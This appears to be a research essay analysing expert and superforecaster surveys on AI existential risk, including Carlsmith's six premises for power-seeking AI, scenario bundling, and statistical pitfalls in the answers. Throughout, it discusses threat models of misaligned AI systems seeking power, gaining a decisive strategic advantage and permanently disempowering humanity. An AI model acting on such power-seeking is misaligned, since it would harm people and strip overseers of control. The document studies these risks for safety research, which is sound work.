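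A change in wording does not necessarily affect a correlation. If it added 5 points to everyone's answer, the correlation with other beliefs would stay the same. But pooling the 879 takeoff answers without adjusting for which question was asked would combine answers given on different scales. It would be safer to calculate a separate correlation for each takeoff question, with roughly 285 people in each, and compare the three.

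### The dispute over framing and participation

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to the whole AI Impacts approach in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, arguing that the survey's framing undermines its findings. They say that AI researchers have no special knowledge of the future, and that asking them for a probability of human extinction hides their uncertainty and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They also note that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk.

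O'Donovan and colleagues ran a survey in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. They asked respondents to write down the one thing about AI that worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use, 10% for misuse and 9% for misinformation. Another 4% named the concentration of power in a few dominant actors.

These results are compatible with AI Impacts' results. Someone could put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about fraud or propaganda, which are already happening. The open question is useful for finding out what researchers think about without prompting, but it measures clustering poorly because a respondent who fears both a concentration of power and human extinction has to choose one. The two beliefs may therefore look like alternatives even if they usually go together.

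Another criticism is that people who worry about AI risk may be more willing to take the AI Impacts survey. In the FAQ, Grace replies that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and that 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. 15% of the people contacted took part. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6% for their survey, but that counts everyone who started it. They analysed responses from about 4% of the people they invited.

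Grace also notes that only 10.3% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought about them little or very little, the median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. This is good evidence that a committed minority did not produce the 5% median, but it does not answer the objection that the wording of the questions steers people towards extinction as an answer.

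A small group of respondents can affect a correlation much more than a median, so a reliable median does not guarantee a reliable correlation. Suppose that a tenth of respondents average 40 points higher than everyone else on both a fast takeoff and a catastrophe, and that the two answers are unrelated within that tenth and within the rest, with a standard deviation of 20 points in each. The correlation in the full sample would be about 0.26, entirely because of the small group. Leaving the group out would change the medians only slightly, but the correlation would fall to zero. The public data include how much thought each respondent had given to the subject, so a reanalysis could calculate the correlation with and without the tenth who had thought about it most.

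## A survey that put the whole scenario into one answer

The AI Impacts surveys had no question about a single decisive actor. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's August 2020 survey, published as *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, included that belief, but only in an answer option that also contained the other two.

The 75 safety and governance researchers who replied (56% of those invited) were asked to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to say how likely it was that each of five scenarios was the one that had occurred. A sixth option covered "other scenarios". An answer of 10% therefore meant that a scenario made up a tenth of the total risk, however large the respondent thought that risk was.

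### Three beliefs in one option

The first option, "Superintelligence", describes a single AI system with hostile goals that "quickly becomes sufficiently capable for complete world domination" and leaves the future with very little of what we value. "Quickly" implies a fast takeoff, although the survey question gave no timescale in months or years. The single system is the decisive actor, and "complete world domination" is Bostrom's standard for a decisive strategic advantage. Because the system then ruins the future, the scenario also includes an unstoppable strike.

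None of the other options contains all three beliefs. Two of them come from *What failure looks like*, an essay by Paul Christiano.

| Option | Fast takeoff | Single decisive actor | Unstoppable strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | Yes | Yes, one AI system | Yes |
| *What failure looks like*, part 2 | Not stated | No, several AI systems | Yes, or something close to it |
| *What failure looks like*, part 1 | Not stated | No, several AI systems | No, humans lose some influence for good |
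| War between humans, made worse by AI | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Deliberate misuse of AI | Not stated | One or more actors | Not stated |

"Superintelligence" is also narrower than the three beliefs together, because the decisive actor has to be an AI with hostile goals. A respondent might expect one government to go through a fast takeoff first and then conquer the world with obedient AI. This person would hold all three beliefs but would probably classify the scenario as misuse.

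Some answers under "other scenarios" may have been similar. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* draws on every description that respondents wrote for that option. Some described a terrible world that AI makes too stable to change, and Martin created the category "totalitarianism" for them. It includes cases in which one ideology gains a large lead in AI and imposes its values on everyone else, who cannot resist.

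### What the researchers answered

The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios and 20% for "other scenarios". The means were higher, at 15% to 18% for the named scenarios and 25% for "other scenarios". For "Superintelligence", a quarter of the answers were at or below 5% and a quarter were at or above 20%.

Few respondents can have divided the total equally among the six options, although these averages are close to the 17% that an equal split would give each one. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett found that 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios, and that each scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent. Answers for "Superintelligence" were on average 13 percentage points from the mean. That distance would have been about 28 points if the respondents had formed six equal groups, each certain of a different option.

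The respondents had little confidence in these numbers. Their median certainty rating was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (probabilities as reliable as those of a fair die).

Most of them (69%) had also lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence" since their first year in the field. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett warn against reading this as a loss of belief in a fast takeoff. Respondents may just have come to think that one of the other scenarios would happen first. Nearly all of those scenarios had become prominent only in the previous four years or so.

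For example, suppose someone thought "Superintelligence" was 6% likely and all other AI catastrophes together were 4% likely, so that "Superintelligence" made up 60% of the total risk. If they then read about war and misuse and raised their estimate for the other catastrophes to 24%, the share for "Superintelligence" would fall to 20%, even though their view of takeoff hadn't changed.

### Why one answer hides the connections

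A bundled question covers several beliefs but takes a single answer. Such questions are common in AI forecasting. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), for instance, asks for probabilities of whole scenarios of AI progress.

Unfortunately, very different views lead to the same answer. The following comparison of three respondents illustrates this, leaving aside the hostile goals and the assumption that a catastrophe has happened.

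| Respondent | Fast takeoff | Single actor, given a fast takeoff | Unstoppable strike, given both | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 46% | 46% | 46% | 10% |
| B | 10% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| C | 100% | 100% | 10% | 10% |

A thinks the three events are unrelated. B doubts there will be a fast takeoff but is certain that the other two would follow if there were. C is sure of a fast takeoff and a single winner, and doubts only that the winner could defeat everybody else. A survey of 75 people like A would give the same result as a survey of 75 people like B, although B's beliefs depend on one another completely and A's not at all.

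High answers are more informative than low ones, because a scenario can't be more likely than any of its parts. The respondent who gave "Superintelligence" 70% or more must also have thought that, given a catastrophe, each of the three beliefs was at least 70% likely to be true. About three-quarters of respondents gave "Superintelligence" 20% or less, but this doesn't show that most of them rejected even one of the three beliefs. Someone who gives each belief a 58% chance and treats them as independent also arrives at about 20% for the combination.

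The answers are even harder to interpret because the question asks respondents to assume a catastrophe. Suppose one person thinks "Superintelligence" is 2% likely and all other AI catastrophes together are 2% likely, while another person gives them 20% and 60%. The first person would answer 50% and the second 25%, even though the second thinks the scenario is ten times as likely.

Differences this large are realistic. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, based on the team's longer unpublished paper, reports respondents' estimates of the overall chance of an AI catastrophe ranging from 0.1% to 100%, with a median of about 10%.

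A survey could separate takeoff speed from the number of winners by splitting the option up. It might ask respondents to assume that AI systems had taken over, and then to divide 100% among four cases:

| | One AI system | Several AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 30% | 10% |
| Slow takeoff | 10% | 50% |

Under these answers, a takeover after a fast takeoff would have a 75% chance of being the work of one system (30 / 40), compared with 17% after a slow takeoff (10 / 60). No option in the 2020 survey specified either of the mixed cases, although both have been discussed seriously. Kokotajlo argued that a single winner could emerge from gradual progress. The researcher Andrew Critch has described a "flash economy", in which several AI systems become superintelligent within months and agree to divide up the Earth.

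### Weak correlations and a fixed total

In a comment on the published results, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asked whether the scenarios that respondents found more likely were strongly correlated. Clarke replied with a list of coefficients and described them as "only weak correlations between some scenarios". Clarke added that the correlations might have been stronger if the survey had not told people to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour.

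The six probabilities have to add up to 100%, so anyone who raises one must lower another. A weak correlation between two answers therefore doesn't show that they are almost unrelated, as it normally would. Psychologists have the same problem with questionnaires that make people rank or choose between statements. *Can High-Dimensional Questionnaires Resolve the Ipsativity Issue of Forced-Choice Response Formats?* calls a measure "ipsative" if its scores add up to the same total for every person. According to *The Motivational Value Systems Questionnaire (MVSQ)*, the average correlation among $k$ such scores is $-1/(k-1)$, which is −0.2 for six options.

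We can derive the figure from the fact that the total never varies. Suppose all six answers have the same variance, $\sigma^2$, and every pair has the same correlation, $\rho$. The variance of the total is the sum of the six variances and the 30 covariances (two for each of the 15 pairs), so

$0 = 6\sigma^2 + 30\rho\sigma^2$, which gives $\rho = -\tfrac{1}{5}$

A coefficient of −0.2 would therefore not be evidence that people who favour one scenario reject the other. Even a coefficient of 0.1 would suggest that the same people tend to favour both, because it is 0.3 above the baseline.

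The baseline is only approximate for this survey because it assumes that answers vary equally for all six options. If respondents had disagreed only about how much probability to give "other scenarios", and had split the remainder equally, the five named scenarios would have been perfectly correlated with one another. Some respondents also skipped scenarios, which probably explains why the six means add up to slightly more than 100%. With at most 75 respondents, chance alone could easily move a correlation coefficient by 0.2 in either direction.

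Ratios between answers can avoid the problem caused by the fixed total. *Reyes's I* (2025), a statistical paper on measuring spatial patterns in data of this type, explains that a constant sum creates spurious correlations and that the relevant information is in the ratios between the parts. For example, dividing each person's answer for "Superintelligence" by their answer for part 2 of *What failure looks like* would show how they weigh a takeover by one AI system against a takeover by several, regardless of how much they worry about war.

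We could also learn a little about the beliefs combined in "Superintelligence" from the correlation between answers for those two options. Humans lose control completely in both scenarios, but the number of AI systems differs. The correlation should be positive if respondents disagree mainly about whether AI could overpower humanity, and negative if they disagree mainly about whether there will be one such system or many.

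When people disagree about both questions, the two effects can cancel out. Suppose there are four groups of equal size. The first gives 30% to both "Superintelligence" and part 2, the second gives 5% to both, the third gives 30% to "Superintelligence" and 5% to part 2, and the fourth does the reverse. The correlation between the two answers is zero, although everyone has a definite opinion. Comparing two options also can't isolate the link between belief in a fast takeoff and belief in a single decisive actor, because "Superintelligence" is the only option that specifies either of them.

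Some of the correlations may reflect respondents' jobs. Astral Codex Ten reports that people who worked in government or policy were somewhat more concerned about war and misuse, while those in technical work were more concerned about AI that optimises for the wrong thing. The gap was small, roughly 15% compared with 10%, but it would still tend to make the answers for war and misuse rise together, even if respondents saw no causal link between them.

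### Overlapping options and missing results

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett advise readers to treat their findings cautiously. In a comment on *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Schuett specifically mentioned the limitation that the options were not mutually exclusive.

The wording removed some of the overlap between options. Part 1 of *What failure looks like* excluded cases in which "Superintelligence" or part 2 also occurred, and misuse excluded wars that would not have happened without AI. But if terrorists deliberately released a hostile AI that quickly took over the world, both "Superintelligence" and misuse would apply. Two people who expected this could assign their probability to different options, which would make the options look like competing predictions.

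Several respondents pointed out the overlap. The team had struggled with it during about ten trial runs, when one tester would ask for mutually exclusive options and the next would ask to undo the change. At least a few people used "other scenarios" for variations on the named ones, so the published figures for "Superintelligence" may leave out some very similar views.

Clarke also suspected that respondents differed over which details of a scenario had to be true. The summary of "Superintelligence" in Astral Codex Ten ends with "one (or a few)" superintelligent AIs, and anyone who read the option that way could give it a high probability without believing in a single decisive actor. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett also think it was probably a mistake to name the option after Bostrom's book, which describes many scenarios.

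The definition of a catastrophe "due to AI" was broader than some respondents may have realised. It covered any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. One reader noted that this would include a nuclear war in a world without advanced AI, if a well-designed AI would have prevented the war. The team had meant to include such cases but agreed the instructions should have made this clear.

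The team did not register its hypotheses in advance. This matters for the correlations because the six options form 15 pairs, and one or two may stand out by chance.

In June 2021, the team published an abbreviated version of the results and made a fuller one available on request. The full paper does not seem to have come out since. AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023) still described the survey only in the words of the 2021 post.

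Outsiders cannot reanalyse the answers, as they can with the AI Impacts data, because the team promised participants that only its three members would see them. Those three could multiply each participant's answers by their estimate of the overall risk. The results would no longer add up to the same total for everyone, but each participant would still have only one number for "Superintelligence".

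## Reviewers' probabilities for the six premises of Carlsmith's report

In a chained question, respondents estimate how likely each step of a scenario is if the earlier steps have happened. Unlike a single answer for "Superintelligence", these estimates can show which step a respondent doubts. Carlsmith's 2021 report probably has the chain with the most published answers about AI catastrophe. His own probabilities and those of 33 other people are public.

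### The six premises

The report is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people. Each probability is for the period up to 2070 and assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise | What it says | Carlsmith |
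|---|---|---|
| Timelines | It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Alignment difficulty | It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will, but that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| High-impact failures | Some systems seek power in ways that together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
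| Disempowerment | This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| Catastrophe | That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Carlsmith's six probabilities multiply to about 5%. He would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit every premise, and by May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Multiplying is legitimate even if the steps depend on one another, but the probabilities in the chain don't show how strong that dependence is. Measuring it would also require each person's probability for a step if the previous one *failed*, which nobody was asked for. In some cases the dependence is obvious anyway. AI systems could hardly disempower all of humanity without doing a trillion dollars of damage, so the fifth premise depends almost completely on the fourth for everyone.

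### Where the three beliefs fit

None of the six premises includes a fast takeoff. Carlsmith separates five ideas that people often conflate: a takeoff that is fast, one that is faster than past trends would predict, one that leaves a single actor far ahead ("concentrated"), an explosion driven by AI improving AI, and one system repeatedly improving itself. He points out that a takeoff could be fast and still follow past trends, with no one far ahead. His argument doesn't depend on any of the five, though in his experience some people assume that the danger requires some combination of them.

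The premises don't refer to a single decisive actor either. The disempowerment premise covers the combined power of all misaligned systems, including systems that compete with one another. Carlsmith compares humanity's position to that of chimpanzees, who have little power over their future even though no single human or institution rules the world.

The same premise is the closest match for an unstoppable strike, since it is the claim that people fail to prevent or reverse their loss of power. However, it also covers a loss of power without a strike, in which AI systems gradually take over the economy. Someone could therefore give it a probability of 90% while rejecting all three beliefs.

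Takeoff speed still affects the answers. Carlsmith argues that rapid progress would leave less time to learn from early failures and could turn a short lead into a larger advantage. In a reply printed in Garfinkel's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, he gives most weight to two scenarios. In one, some of the AI systems get nearly all the power through something like a decisive strategic advantage. In the other, misaligned systems all over the world gain power within about five years, without a coordinated rebellion. He is more optimistic about slow, piecemeal losses, because people might notice them and respond. His 40% for disempowerment therefore reflects his views about speed and the number of winners, but the chain of premises doesn't separate them.

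### What the twelve reviewers answered

Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review a draft of the report. Carlsmith (2021), in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, published ten of the reviews and later added two more. The reviewers include AI safety researchers, philosophers and two anonymous computer specialists. Eleven answered most or all of the six questions.

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
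|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
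| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous academic | >99% | 50% | – | >80% | well below 1% | well below 0.1% | <0.001% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

The twelfth reviewer, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used a shorter version of the argument from the report's appendix. It has three premises: the systems are feasible, alignment is much harder than building attractive but misaligned systems, and those misaligned systems cause an existential catastrophe. Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* gives these premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Carlsmith gave them 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to about 5%.

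Asking about each premise separately reveals disagreements that a single bundled question would hide. Wallace and the anonymous engineer both arrived at 2%. Wallace doubts that anyone will be able to build the systems by 2070, but thinks that major failures would be almost certain if the first three premises held. The engineer is confident that the systems will be feasible and doubts that they will cause such failures, but gives a 90% chance of disempowerment if they do.

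A single very low answer can dominate the result. Thorstad's overall figure is low mostly because of his answers for alignment difficulty and disempowerment. If both had been 40%, as Carlsmith's were, his total would have been about 0.7%. One commenter on LessWrong's copy of the *Reviews* suggested that people should perhaps be more hesitant to give very low probabilities than very high ones when the numbers will be multiplied.

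### Who joins the beliefs and who separates them

The written reviews contain evidence missing from the probabilities. Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, says that people who argue for an AI takeover tend to assume a single dominant AI and something like "foom", slang for sudden, explosive self-improvement. If someone in a garage could suddenly build such a system in today's world, he writes, "we are doomed". But he expects a world full of other capable AI systems, some working on cyber-defence, in which governments could also bomb a rogue system's data centres or intercept its chip shipments. A misaligned AI would then be one more dangerous agent among many, as powerful states and companies already are.

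Aschenbrenner therefore accepts the connection between the three beliefs but doubts the first, a fast takeoff. He resembles respondent B in the earlier comparison, who doubted only that belief. A survey that recorded only his 20% probability of disempowerment would not show how strongly it depends on takeoff.

In reply, Carlsmith imagines a world run by many AI systems, each trying to maximise clicks on a different website. They are similar enough in power to keep each other in check, but humans can no longer compete with any of them. Aschenbrenner thinks people could get rival systems to fight each other on our behalf. Carlsmith doubts people could reliably get misaligned systems to do this, and worries that they would have to give their chosen system more power to help it win.

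Even so, Carlsmith thinks a single winner is plausible across a range of takeoff speeds, because an actor with a realistic lead might be able to turn that lead into a decisive strategic advantage. Kokotajlo made a similar argument in 2019.

Soares bases much of his reasoning on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage. He argues that high-quality thinking is the main thing an AI would need to gain one, and that its abilities would probably increase in jumps. For example, an AI that understood 90% of how to build a working nanomachine would not have 90% of the impact of one that could build it. Carlsmith was not convinced, because many technologies work badly at first and then improve steadily. The first powered aeroplanes, for instance, flew only hundreds of feet.

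But according to his colleague Rob Bensinger's summary of his replies, Soares thinks survival depends much more on how well prepared people are when the final phase of takeoff begins than on whether that phase lasts three months or three years. AI's contribution to AI research might determine which of these it is, according to the same summary. Both durations count as fast in this report, so he might view a takeoff lasting decades differently.

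| Person | Takeoff | Single decisive actor | Disempowerment | Are the beliefs joined? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Need not be fast | Plausible but not required | 40% | Mostly separate |
| Aschenbrenner | A sudden one would be disastrous | Takeover arguments usually presuppose one | 20% | Joined, but he doubts the first |
| Soares | Expects jumps in ability | Thinks a decisive advantage is clearly possible | 95% for catastrophe in the shorter chain | Accepts much of each |
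| Kokotajlo | Could be gradual | Possible even then | 95% | Separates speed from a single winner |
| Garfinkel | Takes no position | Asks if power would be lost suddenly or piecemeal | 30% | Undecided |

Soares gives high probabilities where Aschenbrenner gives low ones, which would suggest that the beliefs cluster. But the clearest statement that the premises depend on one another comes from Aschenbrenner, the reviewer with the low probabilities.

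Other reviewers' views are harder to classify. Lifland thought that Carlsmith had given too little weight to problems caused by having many actors, yet put the probability of disempowerment at 80%. Levinstein wanted more attention to the balance of power between aligned and misaligned AI systems. Both concerns apply only if several actors matter. Thorstad doubted that any loss of power would be permanent, and this doubt bears on the last of the three beliefs under any kind of takeoff.

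Carlsmith asked Soares how his optimism would change if takeoff were slower, or if a decisive strategic advantage were harder to get. Numerical answers would be the best evidence of how one person's beliefs depend on each other, but Bensinger's summary of Soares's reply contains none.

### The superforecasters' answers

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, put the same six premises to 21 superforecasters, ten of whom it classed as AI experts. They first answered alone, in September 2022, and then discussed the questions as a team. Other superforecasters added their own estimates, and everyone could update one last time in May 2023. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports the medians.

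| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters alone, 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three premises and lower ones to the last three. If people differed only in their general pessimism about AI, the superforecasters should also have given higher probabilities to the last three.

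Many individuals had the same pattern as the medians, which can combine different people's answers. Of the 20 who answered both questions in 2022, nine gave a higher probability than Carlsmith for alignment difficulty and a lower one for disempowerment. Only two gave higher probabilities for both. As a group, the superforecasters expect powerful AI and think it could well be hard to align, but doubt that humans would fail to stop it.

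Carlsmith did not change his estimate much. The written arguments hadn't persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on questions about the distant future. He also thinks the sixth premise is largely a question of ethics, which makes him less inclined to defer to their 40% estimate.

### Do the answers rise and fall together?

Correlating the individual answers is a more direct test. The table below gives the rank correlation between each pair of the first five premises, calculated from the published figures for the ten reviewers and 20 superforecasters who gave a number for all five.

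| Pair of premises | 10 reviewers | 20 superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines and incentives | −0.30 | −0.19 |
| Timelines and alignment difficulty | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Timelines and high-impact failures | −0.35 | 0.05 |
| Timelines and disempowerment | 0.41 | −0.08 |
| Incentives and alignment difficulty | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| Incentives and high-impact failures | 0.68 | −0.45 |
| Incentives and disempowerment | 0.41 | −0.23 |
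| Alignment difficulty and high-impact failures | 0.10 | −0.30 |
| Alignment difficulty and disempowerment | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| High-impact failures and disempowerment | 0.37 | 0.11 |

The average correlation is 0.30 among the reviewers and −0.04 among the superforecasters. If people differed mainly in how pessimistic they were overall, nearly all the pairs would be positively correlated. The reviewers roughly fit this pattern, with eight positive pairs out of ten, but only half of the superforecasters' pairs are positive.

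The highest figure, 0.83, links alignment difficulty to disempowerment. Reviewers who thought alignment was more likely to be hard also tended to give disempowerment a higher probability. This can't simply be because hard alignment makes disempowerment more likely, since every reviewer's answer about disempowerment already assumes that alignment is hard. Carlsmith suspected a similar pattern in his disagreement with Soares. He guessed that he gave more weight than Soares to optimistic possibilities for many separate variables, including takeoff speed, the ease of gaining a decisive advantage and the competence of civilisation.

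These samples are too small to support much confidence in the correlations. With ten people, unrelated answers would produce a correlation beyond ±0.65 about one time in twenty, and the table has ten pairs in which that could happen. The correlation between incentives and high-impact failures is fairly strong in both groups, but it is positive in one and negative in the other.

The table leaves out the catastrophe premise because reviewers interpreted it differently. Aschenbrenner argued that people would fight hard against an AI with terrible goals and probably win, so an AI that did take over would probably be only slightly misaligned. He therefore gave catastrophe 50%. He also said his answer would be lower if he counted milder losses of power as disempowerment. A broader definition of disempowerment can thus raise a person's probability of disempowerment and lower their probability of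 catastrophe, even if they expect the same future.

### Why the overall estimate differs from the product

The superforecasters' medians for May 2023 multiply to about 0.2%, but their median overall estimate was 1%. As the earlier example of two people at 90% and 10% showed, a group's averages need not multiply to its average overall estimate, even if every member is consistent. The gap therefore doesn't show that the superforecasters were inconsistent, or that multiplying the steps made them underestimate the risk.

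With two premises instead of three, those people's own products are 0.81 and 0.01, with a mean of 0.41, while the product of their means is only 0.25. The difference is the covariance, which measures how far the two answers vary together:

$\text{mean}(xy) = \text{mean}(x) \times \text{mean}(y) + \text{cov}(x, y) = 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41$

The effect is large among Carlsmith's reviewers. For the nine who gave a number for all six premises, the mean of their individual products is 11.2%, while the product of the six means is 5.6%. For the 20 superforecasters with complete answers, the figures are 1.5% and 0.9%. Two of these superforecasters, whose answers multiply to 16% and 8%, account for about four-fifths of that 1.5%. A few people can give high probabilities to nearly every premise even if the group has no general tendency to do so.

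However, Good Judgment reported medians, and correlation affects medians differently. If everyone ranked in the same order on every premise, the same person would be in the middle each time, and the medians would multiply to that person's product, which would also be the median product. The gap can even appear when answers are negatively correlated. Suppose three people answer two questions with 90% and 30%, 30% and 90%, and 30% and 30%. The median for each question is 30%, and these medians multiply to 9%, but the median of the three people's products is 27%.

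In the other available samples, the gap between the two figures runs in the opposite direction.

| Group | Product of the medians | Median overall estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's reviewers | about 9% | about 3% |
| Superforecasters alone, 2022 | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Superforecasters, May 2023 | 0.2% | 1% |

Between the two rounds, the risk implied by the superforecasters' answers to the separate premises fell, while their overall estimate rose. New people had joined by the second round, so we can't tell how much of this was due to individuals changing their minds. Correlation across forecasters may therefore be part of the explanation for the 1%, but it is not enough to explain it alone.

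The superforecasters also estimated the risk in a single question. Assuming that AGI exists by 2070, they gave a 6% chance that loss of control over it would cause extinction or drastically curtail humanity's future by 2200. Their medians for the last five premises multiply to 0.26%. Some of this difference must come from the wording, because the single question allows another 130 years and uses a different definition of advanced AI. They gave AGI by 2070 a 40% chance, half of what they gave the systems in Carlsmith's first premise. But the single estimate is more than twenty times higher, so splitting the question into premises may itself lower the result.

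### The multiple-stage objection

Critics call this problem the "multiple-stage fallacy". Carlsmith discussed it in the original report and described three ways in which a chain could mislead.

First, people may not fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true. A forecaster who thinks high-impact failures are unlikely has to picture a world in which AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, then estimate the probability that humans would fail to regain control. If they keep thinking about a more normal world, their estimate will be too low and the premises will seem less dependent on each other than they are. This matters for clustering because the conditional estimates are supposed to capture that dependence.

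The second problem is the number of premises. Someone reluctant to go above 90% for any premise would give at most 53% to a chain of six, but could give 73% to a chain of three. The third is that a catastrophe might happen even if one of the premises is false, so the product is only a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe.

Soares thought even his 77% was a bit too low, probably because he hadn't properly allowed for the fallacy. Kokotajlo had the same worry. His six answers multiply to 44%, but he gave an overall estimate of 65%.

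Soares and Lifland also objected to the direction of the argument. Carlsmith lists things that must all go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, so one going right is enough to prevent it. Soares thought the argument should treat survival as the outcome that requires many conditions. Lifland similarly wanted the report to ask how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe was very unlikely, instead of how it could avoid one particular catastrophe. The choice matters because a forecaster who is reluctant to give high probabilities will give a lower estimate for whichever outcome requires many conditions. If survival requires six things to go right and the forecaster won't go above 90% for any of them, they must put survival at 53% or less and catastrophe at 47% or more.

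Carlsmith replied that shorter chains can hide how many things have to happen. Some events do require many conditions, and a bias in one method doesn't prove that another is better. He also reworked his argument into the three-premise version and into versions about things going well, and got about 5% risk each time. He admitted that this was a weak check, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises. The check also doesn't address the point made by Soares and Lifland, who wanted a list of things that must *all* go right. His positive versions instead list several ways to avoid catastrophe, any one of which is enough.

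Good Judgment put the objection to the superforecasters by asking whether the product of their answers differed from the probability they would have given without the chain, and in which direction. In the 2022 figures, at least twelve of the 21 gave an overall estimate that almost exactly matched their product. They may have found the product convincing, but it seems more likely that most of them simply multiplied their answers. If so, we can't use their overall estimates to judge whether the chain lowered the result.

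Three people gave overall estimates clearly above the product of their six probabilities, and one gave an estimate below it. Of those three, one gave 5% when the product was 0.007%, and another gave 15% when it was 0.4%. Each of these two estimates is the same as that person's answer for disempowerment, so they may have repeated the earlier answer by mistake. Another superforecaster answered "20% or around 0%". A better test would randomly assign forecasters to give either the six probabilities or only the overall one, so that nobody could calculate one answer from the other.

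## Forecasts made on the assumption of fast progress

The most direct test of within-person dependence is to compare a person's probability of a catastrophe with the probability they give assuming that AI has taken off quickly. The difference shows how strongly that person connects speed with catastrophe. Carlsmith's chain of premises lacks this pair of forecasts.

The two answers also constrain each other. Write F for fast progress and C for a catastrophe. The overall probability of C has to be at least as high as the probability of F and C together, so

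$P(C \mid F) \le \dfrac{P(C)}{P(F)}$

A consistent forecaster who gives fast progress a 20% chance can therefore multiply their estimate of C by at most 5 when they assume F, while one who gives it an 8% chance can multiply theirs by at most 12.5.

### The pilot on faster AI research

In 2025, METR ran a pilot study of such forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute. METR measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks, and the Institute organises forecasting tournaments and expert surveys. The participants were ten superforecasters and eight "experts" with experience of forecasting AI. Five of these experts had an advanced degree in a relevant field or had done machine-learning research.

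The study measured speed by "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice as much computing power as an old one, and its algorithms need only half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Participants estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018. Predicting this threefold acceleration is a much weaker claim than predicting a fast takeoff, because it doesn't require AI to become vastly superhuman.

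The median expert gave the acceleration a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When they assumed that AI would outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. The gap shrank from 12 percentage points to 2.5, almost entirely because the superforecasters' median rose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that forecasters' estimates rose to 18% in this scenario, but this is true only of the superforecasters.

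The groups still disagreed under other assumptions. Assuming that a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts in the pilot thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

METR also asked about four extreme events that would indicate explosive growth or instability, such as world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year, or a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. For every event, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave significantly higher probabilities when they assumed a threefold acceleration, and the relative increases were similar. The gap between the groups remained even when they assumed a tenfold acceleration.

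Both groups connect speed with danger, but a rough calculation shows that little of this gap comes from their disagreement about speed. Suppose a superforecaster gives the acceleration 8% and an extreme event 0.5%. By the inequality above, they can give the event at most 6.25% if the acceleration happens (0.5 / 8). Even if they became certain of the acceleration, they would reach only about a third of the experts' 18%. If they adopted the experts' 20% for the acceleration, they would reach at most 1.25%.

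The written explanations suggest that some of the gap between the experts and the superforecasters may come from imagining different worlds under the same assumption. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply AGI, and expected AGI to change energy use massively. The superforecasters were divided on whether this acceleration implied AGI. They also doubted that AGI would cause such large changes, because of physical and technical barriers and because people would intervene.

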